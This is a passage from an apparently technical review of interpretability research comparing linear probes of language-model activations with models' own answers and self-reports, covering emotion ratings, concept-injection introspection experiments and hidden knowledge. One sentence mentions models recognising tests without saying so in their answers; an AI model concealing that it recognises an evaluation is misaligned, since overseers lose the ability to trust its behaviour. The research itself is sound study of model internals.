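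If removing a direction doesn't change the output, the model may still use the concept, because another part of the activation may carry it or another pathway may compensate. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction therefore doesn't test whether the model needs the information.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how information can survive. The classes differ by (2, 0), and the best probe has weights (1, −0.8) and an AUC of 0.99. If we remove the component of every activation along those weights, only the component along (0.8, 1) is left. The original probe is now useless, since every text gets the same score. But the class averages still differ along the remaining direction:

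$$\text{difference} = \frac{0.8 \times 2}{\sqrt{1.64}} = 1.25, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{0.64 + 1 + 2(0.8)(0.8)}{1.64}} = 1.33$$

A newly trained probe would therefore separate the classes by 0.94 standard deviations, giving an AUC of about 0.75. After removing a direction, researchers need to train a new probe before they can say the concept is gone.

### Predicting activations from features

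An ordinary probe predicts a feature from the activations. Shen and colleagues reverse this with an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from a list of features. They fit a ridge regression with all the features, then remove one group of features, refit, and measure how much the prediction worsens. The error is the unexplained variance,

$$UV = \frac{\text{sum of squared errors}}{\text{total variation in the activations}} = 1 - R^2$$

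and the contribution of a group, such as grammatical features, is

$$UV_{\text{without the group}} - UV_{\text{all features}}$$

Encoding probes help separate correlated features. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so an ordinary probe that seems to detect grammar may be detecting only word identity. An encoding probe measures how much grammar explains beyond word identity. In BERT, removing the grammatical features increased the probe's error, and removing the word features increased it more, so grammar contributes something of its own, though less than the words do.

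Encoding probes also put features on a common scale. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and individual speech sounds with 70.3%. These accuracies don't measure which feature contributes more to the activations, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Measured with an encoding probe, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, the speaker's identity contributed more. In the fine-tuned model's top layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds, but they contributed almost nothing to the activations.

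A concept can account for little of the variance in activations and still be easy to read and used by the model. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent numbers, each with variance 1, and a concept present in half of the texts raises one of them by 4. A probe on that number would have an AUC of 0.998, although the concept would account for only 0.1% of the total variance. The model could also rely heavily on that number.

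For ESG text, a researcher could predict the activations from word counts, sentence length and the environmental label, then predict them again without the label. If the error increased, the activations would vary with the label in a way that word counts and sentence length don't explain. The increase could still come from something correlated with the label that the researcher left out, such as the industry or the type of document. Shen and colleagues also caution that the measured contribution of a group of features depends on how richly the researcher describes that group, and a yes-or-no label describes environmental content in much less detail than thousands of word counts describe vocabulary.

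## What does a model's self-report measure?

We can ask a model about a concept without labelled texts or access to its activations. For example, we can ask whether the contractor's sentence about green traffic lamps contains environmental content, which gives us the model's own answer about a text. We can also ask how strongly the model is thinking about the environment, from 0 to 9, which gives us a state report about the model itself.

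A model's report about its own answer is easy to check because annotators can label the text. No such labels exist for a report about the model's internal state, so the best available check is to compare the report with a probe's reading of the activations, which may itself be wrong. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, made this comparison for eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models' ratings of their own states contained almost no information about what the probes had read just before the question. In other experiments, researchers insert a concept into the activations and ask whether the model detects it. Some models sometimes do, but researchers disagree about what this ability amounts to.

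The format of a question doesn't show which kind of report it calls for. When a model rates a Federal Reserve text from 0 to 100 for hawkishness, the rating counts as the model's own answer. So does a rating of how happy the user seems in a conversation, because the evidence is in the conversation.

### Turning a reply into a number

The simplest way to read a self-report is to take the word or digit the model writes. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Both discard most of the information in the probabilities.

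For a yes-or-no question, the normalised probability of "yes", which gave the own-answer scores on the ESG sentences, keeps more of it. It depends only on the logit margin $m$:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

A margin of 2 gives a score of 0.88 and a margin of −2 gives 0.12. Because the score is divided by the sum of the "yes" and "no" probabilities, it does not show how likely the model is to write something else. If "yes" has a probability of 2%, "no" has 1%, and the other 97% goes to openings such as "The" or "As", the score is 0.67 even though the model would rarely give either answer.

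For a scale from 0 to 9, the equivalent is the expected digit:

$$r = 0 \cdot P(0) + 1 \cdot P(1) + \dots + 9 \cdot P(9)$$

with the ten probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that after one conversation a model gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, and after another it gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 5 a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding returns 7 both times, but the expected digits are 7.4 and 6.2. The average can also hide disagreement, since an even split between 0 and 9 gives 4.5, the same as an even split between 4 and 5.

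Martorell and Bianchi compared greedy, sampled and expected digits on 32,000 ratings. Greedy digits had an entropy of only 0.5 to 1.1 bits, depending on the state being rated. An even split between two digits would give 1 bit, and an even spread over all ten would give 3.3. The expected digit varied about as much as the sampled digit, without the noise of sampling. It also agreed best with the probe, which was read just after the question. For happiness, its rank correlation with the probe was 0.44, compared with 0.35 for greedy digits and 0.31 for sampled ones.

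### Wording, option order and preferred labels

The margin between two answers depends on more than the text. In a simple model,

$$m = s + c + d$$

where $s$ is the evidence in the text, $c$ is the model's general preference for one label over the other, and $d$ is the effect of the order in which the prompt lists the options. If a text provides evidence of 1.5 in favour of "yes" but the model's preference for "no" is worth 2, the margin is −0.5. The model answers "no", and the normalised probability is 0.38 instead of 0.82.

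Swapping the options changes the sign of $d$, so asking in both orders and averaging the two margins removes it. The label preference $c$ remains, but a new threshold corrects it if it is the same for every text. Neither correction works if the effects differ from text to text.

Such effects are common in questionnaires given to language models. Martorell and Bianchi cite Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who found that survey answers depend on the order and labelling of the options, and Salecha and colleagues, who found that answers become more socially desirable when a model can infer that someone is assessing it. In a study by Tagliabue and Dung, answers on a welfare scale changed when the researchers rephrased the questions without changing their meaning.

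Label preferences are harder to correct when a model reports its own state, because no labelled examples exist for setting the threshold. If a model rates its happiness at 7 after nearly every conversation, 7 may just be the digit it tends to write. In that case, only differences in its ratings between conversations can be informative, and these can be compared with activations.

### Ratings and probes in 800 conversations

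For each model, Martorell and Bianchi generated 100 conversations of ten turns, with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the user. Sixty topics were everyday, such as planning a move, and forty were meant to elicit a particular state. After each turn, they asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was "right now", from 0 to 9. They put each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw earlier questions or ratings.

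They also trained a probe for each state. The model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite instructions, for example to be a happy assistant and to be a sad one. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, with each component divided by its variance. This is Fisher's linear discriminant with the covariances between components ignored.

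Before using the probes, the researchers checked them in two ways. They steered responses in opposite directions along each probe and had another language model judge which response sounded, for example, happier or more focused. The judge picked the intended response in 63 to 97% of pairs, with a median of 82%, against 50% for guessing. They also told the models mid-conversation to respond "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way, then removed the instruction and scored the response with the probes. The scores differed in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly in 31.

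These checks show that the probes detect the manner of a response, which Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge may be closer to expressed emotion than to a separate internal state. But a happiness rating would be a poor measure of either if it didn't follow how happy the model's last response sounded.

The main comparison uses two probe scores. One is the average over the model's last response before the question. The other is the score at the token where the model's answer begins. Each association in the table is the change in the rating, in standard deviations (SD), per SD of the probe score, after removing the general trend over the conversation. All figures are averages over the eight models.

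| | Happiness | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rating, turn 1 to 10 (points) | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.46 | +0.30 |
| Change in probe score, turn 1 to 10 (SD) | −0.63 | −0.51 | −0.33 | +0.64 |
| Association before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Association after the question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Over ten turns, the models rated themselves as happier, more interested and more focused, while the probe scores for all three fell. If the probes are right, a researcher with only the ratings would have got the direction of the change wrong.

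Within conversations, the probe score before the question explained 1.0% of the variation in ratings, and the score after it explained 8.4%. The words "right now" in the question don't fully explain the low first figure. When the researchers instead asked how the model had felt while writing its last response, the association between its ratings and the probe score for that response was still no higher than 0.11.

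### What the question does to the activations

Martorell and Bianchi measured the effect of asking for a self-report by comparing the probe score at the start of the model's answer with the score at the start of its next message when the conversation continued without the question. The question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 SD. Asking about the length of the last response shifted it by a similar amount and, on average, in the same direction.

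The question also removed most of the differences between conversations. Scores with and without the question correlated at only 0.00 to 0.17, while scores at the start of two consecutive responses correlated at 0.41 to 0.58. A constant shift would have done no harm, because the happiest conversation would still have had the highest score.

Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking a model about its state changes that state. The format of the answer could also explain much of the shift. Every question required just a number as the answer, and the instruction for a bored assistant had specified minimal responses with little detail. The interest score fell by 5.3 SD, more than any other score. If the interest probe partly detects that a very short answer is coming, we would expect such a drop even if the model had not become bored.

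The association after the question is also hard to interpret because the activation at that point produces the rating and, as the researchers note, may already encode the digit. When they asked about length instead, the association between the probe score after the question and the happiness rating fell from 0.33 to 0.07. Reading the probe only after the question can therefore make ratings look more informative than they are. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares ratings with emotion probes in this way, and the correlations are moderate at best.

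### Ratings that follow the wrong state

Even after the question, a rating was often more strongly associated with another state's probe than with its own. Its own probe had the strongest association in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with the 8 expected on average from picking one of the four probes at random. In Llama-3.2-3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the happiness probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. Similarity between the probes explained little of this mismatch.

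The model's ratings of itself may partly describe the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi also asked the model how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user and "the assistant" seemed. Its ratings of itself had associations of 0.27 to 0.38 with its ratings of the user, close to the 0.31 to 0.44 with its ratings of the assistant. A cheerful conversation could raise all three ratings, in which case the model's ratings of itself would be closer to answers about the text than to reports of its own state.

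Larger models distinguished better between themselves and the user, and their ratings of different states were less alike. But the association between their ratings and the probe's reading before the question didn't increase with size in either the Llama or the Gemma family. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so this doesn't rule out better reports from much larger ones. The study also used only one question format, compressed all models to 4 bits per weight, and didn't let them reason before answering.

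An earlier version of the study was far more favorable to numeric self-report, describing it as a viable tool for tracking internal states. That version used 40 conversations per model and concentrated on Llama-3.2-3B. It found that ratings and probe scores shared 12 to 54% of their variation in that model, and up to 93% in Llama-3.1-8B. The later version deserves more weight because it covers more models and conversations and directly compares probe scores before and after the question.

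### Steering the ratings

A model's rating of its own state could correlate with a probe's output because both depend on the conversation. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, therefore ask for a causal connection between the internal state and the report. In their view, a model's description of how it wrote a poem doesn't qualify as introspection, because the model can produce a plausible description without that connection.

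Martorell and Bianchi tested for a causal connection by steering. They added each probe's direction to the activations throughout the conversation, the question and the start of the answer, and then subtracted it instead. The rating changed significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The average difference in rating between adding and subtracting was 2.1 points for happiness and about 1 point for the other states.

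Random directions also moved the ratings, sometimes more than the probe did. In Llama-3.2-3B, the probe had a larger effect than all 20 random directions of the same length for interest, focus and impulsivity, but not for happiness. In the 1B model, the probe had a larger effect than all the random directions only for happiness.

Steering only part of the text shows where the effect comes from. The table gives the change in Llama-3.2-3B's ratings, in points:

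| Where the direction was added or subtracted | Happiness | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 0.46 | 0.65 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| Conversation only | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Last response only | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Question and start of answer | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

Steering the activations in the model's last response moved that response's probe score by 9 to 16 SD, far beyond normal variation, but hardly changed the model's self-rating. The model could have used those activations through attention when it produced the rating, but for three of the four states it apparently didn't. The rating depends causally on the activations while the model is answering the rating question, and a user who asks "how happy are you?" wants to know about a different state.

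Other self-reports may do better. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Kumaran and colleagues, which suggests that a model computes its verbal confidence while it generates an answer and then holds it until asked for it. They also cite Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicts its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on its outputs does.

### Detecting a concept injected into the activations

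In ordinary conversations, nobody knows the true state that a model's report should match. Jack Lindsey's concept-injection experiments create a known state by adding a concept vector, such as one for "bread", to the model's activations. The researcher then asks whether the model notices anything. Since the text doesn't mention bread, a correct report can't come from reading the prompt.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude Opus 4.1 that someone might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and compared trials with and without an injection. The model sometimes detected the injection and named the concept. In Lindsey's examples, it reported the injection immediately, before it had written anything about the concept that could have revealed the injection, so the detection must have taken place in the activations. He warns that the rest of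 such a reply may still be made up.

Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports a detection rate of about one in five, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 100 trials, so the rate is low but not necessarily zero. It is still clearly below the 20% detection rate.

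These rates depend on how the researchers word the question and score the replies. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the researchers tell the model that they inject a thought on half of the trials, and ask, "Do you detect an injected thought?" A language model grades the replies, with separate instructions for judging whether the model detected an injection and whether it named the right concept. A reply that reports an injected thought about an unrelated concept can therefore count as detection but not as identification.

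In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations on earlier text. By default, the model reported an injection in 0.3% of cases. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by 0.6 percentage points. So a model's "no" can be weak evidence that it has detected nothing. As vgel, Vaněk and colleagues point out in *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, a model's probability of saying "yes" can rise slightly without changing its written answer.

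The same document also made the model better at identifying the injected concept. The mutual information between the injected concept and the one the model named rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give 3.17 bits, so the model was well above chance but far from reliable.

### What critics make of these results

An injection might raise the probability of "yes" without the model detecting anything. Suppose the model's margin is normally −6, so it answers "yes" 0.25% of the time. If the injection makes all its outputs less certain and halves the margin to −3, it answers "yes" 4.7% of the time, 19 times as often. The injection would also cause more wrong answers to unrelated questions. *Introspection or entropy?* tests for this by comparing the shift towards "yes" on the introspection question with the shift on factual questions where the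 injected concept is irrelevant. It concludes that current open models fail its criteria for introspection.

A general disturbance can't explain why a model names the right concept more often than chance, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues use their mutual-information result to rule out explanations based on noise. But there may be a simpler explanation, because adding a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in any reply. A model that is going to name something may name bread for that reason alone.

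Lederman and Mahowald (2026) reproduced Lindsey's detection results in large open models and found that the models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. Wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and came earlier in the reply than correct ones. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the models introspect, but in a way that doesn't depend on which concept is present. Such a mechanism would be useful for noticing tampering, but it would not reveal whether the model is processing governance or climate policy.

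*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a report introspective. The first is privileged access, meaning the model's report must be more accurate than the prediction of a classifier given only the input. In one experiment, models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own activations, and such classifiers did as well as the models. These classifiers are the same kind of text-only baseline used for probes.

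Their second condition is that the model must represent its own representation. If adding a "happy" direction raises the happiness rating, the direction may simply make cheerful words and high digits more likely, or the model may detect that its activations encode happiness and report that. Both explanations predict a higher rating, so we need a test for which their predictions differ. When Singh and colleagues tested injection detection, models couldn't reliably tell changes to their activations from changes to their input, which suggests they were responding to anomalies in general.

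In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues require more than a causal connection. They count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. They tested this with temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's sampling is. A model could infer a high temperature from its own erratic text, but so could anyone else who reads it. They found that models can seem to introspect on their temperature by a looser definition but not by this one.

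The choice of definition matters less to someone who only wants a measurement. A self-report can be accurate even if an outsider could have produced it from the text. But such a report isn't evidence that the model has access to anything the text doesn't show, and that access is the reason for asking the model about its state.

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) describes the results of reproducing existing injection experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026 as "fairly messy". He also examined whether models deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves as AIs, which could hide a real ability to introspect. He finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection, which weakens the case for it. He considers the question open because outsiders can't run these tests on the leading companies' closed models, which are the most plausible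 candidates for introspection. He thinks researchers at those companies now have to show that their models are different.

The evidence supports only the claim that some models respond to changes in their activations that aren't visible in the prompt, and sometimes name the concept involved. It is less certain that models can also report their ordinary states. Vgel and colleagues argue that a model that can detect injected concepts can presumably access its naturally occurring activations as well. But an injection is an unusual disturbance, and a mechanism that detects unusual disturbances might not detect an ordinary state such as mild interest in a conversation.

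### Why own answers need their own test

None of these experiments measures how well a model judges a text. When someone asks whether a sentence contains environmental content, the sentence is in the prompt, so the model can answer correctly without access to its own states. This is how models' own answers could reach AUCs of 0.83 to 0.98 on the ESG sentences, even though models in the same size range gave nearly uninformative happiness ratings.

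A model's own answer could be wrong even if its introspection were perfect. After reading a sentence about green traffic lamps, a model could accurately report that its activations encode "environment", even though the sentence doesn't count under the annotators' rule. Injection experiments can't detect such errors because they deliberately keep the concept out of the text. In Martorell and Bianchi's study, the model's ratings of the user are own answers, but there are no human labels to check them against.

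The question's effect on the activations is a problem for a state report, because the aim is to measure the state before the question was asked. But that effect is necessary for the model's own answer, and a probe that reads the end of a wrapper also relies on it. A probe trained on bare sentences may still fail at the end of a rating question, where the scores in Martorell and Bianchi's study moved by about 3 SD.

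## When do activations carry information that the answer omits?

A probe can be more accurate than a model's answer without revealing anything the answer omits. The answer may depend on a badly placed threshold, or the probe may have learned the annotators' rule from labels that the model wasn't given. When Villuri and colleagues separated these explanations in a controlled experiment, most of the apparently hidden information was already in the model's output scores. The evidence for omitted information is stronger for obscure facts and for signs of test recognition that don't appear in the answer.

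### From activations to an answer

Activations can't contain more about a text than the text does, so a claim about omitted information has to specify who is reading. In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a measure called usable information. Choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and ask how much the activation $h$ helps the best of them to predict a label $C$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to C) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(C)\right] - \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f(C \mid h)\right]$$

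The first term is the loss of the best guess without the activation. If half of the texts contain the concept, this loss is 1 bit per text. If the best probe is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, its loss is 0.47 bits. The activation then provides 0.53 bits of usable information, while an answer that is always "yes" provides none.

Villuri and colleagues apply this idea to the steps by which a model answers a yes-or-no question, although they measure usable information with AUC rather than bits. The model computes the logit margin $m$ from its final activation, and the margin determines the answer:

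$$h \;\to\; m = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) \cdot h \;\to\; \text{"yes" if } m > 0$$

Here $w_{\text{yes}}$ and $w_{\text{no}}$ are the model's output weights for the two words. The margin is therefore also a linear probe, except that nobody fitted its weights to the labels. Reducing the long vector to a single number discards information, and reducing that number to a single bit discards more, none of which later steps can recover.

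Suppose the answers are no better than chance. The AUCs of the margin and of a trained probe then point to one of three explanations:

| Explanation | Margin's AUC | Probe's AUC | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| The readout misses the verdict | About 0.5 | High | Access to the activations |
| No readable verdict | Low | Low | Neither |

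Real models can have more than one of these problems. A low probe score also rules out only what a linear probe can find.

### 1,200 times yes

The logic experiment used 30 patterns of argument, each written on 20 topics. For each of the 600 arguments, Qwen3-0.6B judged both the true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single edit. Most edits reversed a statement, and some swapped two items, such as the component that had built successfully and the one that had passed its tests. The model answered yes all 1,200 times.

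To test the probe on unfamiliar logic, Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 patterns and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this until each pattern had been held out once. The probe's AUC was 0.964, compared with 0.887 for the margin, which needed no training.

The margins of true and false conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart on average. If both follow a normal distribution with the same variance, this separation $d$ determines both the AUC and the best possible accuracy on balanced data:

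$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.22) = 0.89, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) = \Phi(0.86) = 0.81$$

The observed values were 0.887 and, after Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from 0 to about 2.93, an accuracy of 81.0%. With the threshold at 0, the model's accuracy was 50% because the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Even for false conclusions, the average margin was at least 3.7 standard deviations above zero, so we would expect less than one "no" in 600.

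They fitted the new threshold on 29 patterns and tested it on the remaining one. Using the median margin as the threshold worked just as well and needed no labels, but it required knowing that half of the conclusions were true. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The examples moved the average margin to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the margin's AUC rose only slightly, from 0.880 to 0.893. When the model could reason at length before answering, its accuracy was 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%.

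The misplaced threshold was thus the main problem, but the readout also did not capture some of the information in the activations. The classes were 2.28 standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, compared with 1.72 for the margin, and the probe's AUC was 0.076 higher (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.096).

Some of the probe's success didn't depend on logic. Without the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, probably because many false conclusions sound implausible on their own. For conclusions that kept the same words but swapped roles, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592. These cases are the best evidence that the model had worked out whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

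### Larger models and other wordings

The gap between margin and probe nearly closes in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free-form answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, restricted to yes or no | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin's AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

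The 8B model's free-form accuracy is low because 113 of its replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". A researcher who compared only free-form accuracy with the probe would have concluded that the 8B model's answers omit more information than the 4B model's.

The probe still corrected 52 (63%) of the 4B model's 82 errors. Across all 1,200 conclusions, the probe was 95.0% accurate and made 60 errors, so it must also have misjudged about 30 conclusions that the model got right. Overall, the probe got 22 more conclusions right than the model did.

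The threshold depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options in five models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful labels, such as yes and no, accuracy fell almost steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Arbitrary labels could reverse the margin. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, so it separated the classes almost perfectly but in the wrong direction. Correcting this would require reversing the margin's sign, because no threshold could help.

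### A maze with no verbal clues

In a second task, an ant moves around a grid and the model judges whether a statement about the ant's final position is true. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the statement alone doesn't reveal whether it is true, and a probe given only the statement had an AUC of exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered yes every time.

On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. This is close to the case with no readable verdict, and it shows that the probe doesn't always find a strong signal. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe, so the readout missed more than it did in the logic task. By the same normal approximation, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 56% for the margin and 65% for the probe.

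### When the model writes the conclusion itself

Many claims about hidden knowledge come from studies in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues did this with the logic problems and compared probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as length, format and completeness. With keyword-based labels, the classifier had an AUC of 0.870 on new patterns and the probe had 0.856. With more careful labels from two language models, the classifier had an AUC of 0.947 for the 4B model and the probe had 0.818.

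The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are visible in the text. The probe may have detected more than that, but this design can't show it. The keyword labels worsened this problem because they depended partly on the answer's form. Under them, 15.7% of answers counted as correct, compared with 5.5% under the stricter labels.

### What kind of tool does a request need?

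A larger gap between probes and answers appears in work on AI agents, which must decide what a user's request requires before they choose a tool. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, classified requests by three yes-or-no properties:

- whether the request needs information from outside the model and the prompt
- whether it needs processing, such as a calculation or comparison
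- whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking

They trained probes on 1,600 labelled requests and tested them on 920 others. The models also classified the same 920 requests in words, after reading the definitions and four examples. The table shows the share of requests for which all three properties were right, where guessing would give 12.5%:

| | Probe | Own answer, four examples | Best text-only baseline |
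|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 68.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 59.7% | 86.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 69.5% | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 54.4% | 86.0% |

The text-only baseline counts words and short character sequences. Two other text-only baselines, a simpler word count and an embedding model from 2022, scored 83% and 84%. All three were trained on the same 1,600 labels as the probes, and they beat the models' own answers by at least 14 points without using activations. For Llama, the probe beats the model's answer by 26 points and the best baseline beats it by 18, so training on labels alone could explain most of the probe's advantage.

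The labels follow conventions that may not be clear from four examples. A request to find a hotel doesn't count as changing the world, even if the user obviously plans to book one. A question about a footballer's current club counts as needing outside information, though a model might be able to answer it without looking it up. Llama's written answers scored 18.5 points below the probe on the need for outside information, but only 1.2 points below it on changes to the world. Thresholds may also contribute to the gap, since the comparison uses the labels the models wrote rather than their probabilities.

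To test whether the probes relied on wording, Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The title suggests that answering requires a search of live inventory, but the number is in the request. The probes got all three properties right for 58 to 62% of these requests, compared with 36 to 39% for the text-only baselines.

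That lead of about 20 points is good evidence that more information can be read from the activations than from the wording the baselines detect, but not that the models' answers omit this extra information. The paper compares probes with the models' own answers only on the main test set, and it acknowledges that a different prompt might elicit better answers.

### How much of the ESG gap is left?

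In the ESG study, the probe was on average 6.1 points more accurate than the models' answers. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that the activations contain information that the model's response doesn't show. The same checks apply here.

We can estimate the effect of the threshold from the AUC. Under the normal approximation, the AUC gives the separation between the classes, and the separation and the share of positives together give the best possible accuracy. Three of the twelve combinations show how much the result varies:

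| | Own answer | Own answer with the best threshold (estimate) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, environmental | 86.4% | 91% | 93.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B, governance | 75.6% | 81% | 86.0% |
| Qwen-3-14B, social | 81.0% | 82% | 91.2% |

The threshold could explain about two thirds of the gap for Llama on environmental content, but it explains almost none of it for Qwen-3-14B on social content. Averaged over all twelve combinations, a better threshold would raise accuracy by only about one point. The estimate is rough, and for Qwen-3-8B on governance it is 3 points below the model's actual accuracy.

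That leaves about five points, and the annotators' labels are the most likely reason for most of them. The models had to judge governance from a definition that mentions board structures, ethics codes and regulatory compliance. But the annotators labeled a sentence about inclusive culture and equal pay as governance, and did not label one about directors' duty to disclose conflicts of interest that way. A model that followed the definition would be marked wrong on both, while a probe trained on a thousand of the annotators' decisions can learn how they applied the concept.

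The embedding baseline supports this explanation, because it was also trained on labels and ranked sentences about as well as the probes without using the studied models' activations. Its embeddings come from a separate 8-billion-parameter language model, so its success doesn't mean that the task is easy. But since the baseline did about as well, the probes' results are only weak evidence about what Llama or Gemma in particular leaves out of its answers.

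A fairer test would use the probe's training labels to fit a classifier to the models' answers too. For example, a researcher could ask a model separately about boards, ethics codes, compliance and pay, then train a logistic regression on the four answer margins. If a probe still ranked sentences better, the activations would contain information that the answers to these questions omit.

### Facts that a model never produces

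The evidence is stronger when the task is to recall a fact, because there are no annotators' conventions to learn. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (7 billion for Mistral) about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model hadn't produced it. They then measured how well different scores ranked the answers:

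$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}$$

Three of the scores use only the model's output probabilities: the probability of writing the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when the researchers ask the model whether the answer is correct. A fourth score comes from a linear probe on the activations for the question and answer together.

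One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two correct answers and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, its probability of "True" ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. The probability of "True" was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group".

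The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and type of fact. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts.

A misplaced threshold can't explain these results, because $K$ compares answers to the same question and doesn't change when a constant is added to all their scores. Asking the model to verify an answer is a much stronger baseline than counting the answers it writes, and it accounts for the small gap in Llama.

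Unlike the output scores, the probe used labels. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on the model's most probable replies when these were correct and on wrong answers sampled at high temperature, so it could have learned to score typical-looking answers higher. This can't easily explain why it ranked "Volvo Buses" above an ordinary answer like "BMW", but a text-only classifier trained on the same pairs would measure how much typicality contributes. Villuri and colleagues list such a control among the steps that earlier work had not taken.

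In practice, choosing the answer with the highest probe score from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever the model had never produced it, accuracy rose to 32.0%. Choosing a correct answer every time the original samples contained one would have given 44.3%. More accuracy was therefore lost because the probe scored wrong answers above correct ones than because correct answers were missing from the samples.

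### Which representations can a model put into words?

Research on Anthropic's Claude models offers a possible reason why a probe can find information that the answer lacks. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$, they measured how a small change to an activation affects the final layer at that token and all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

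$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

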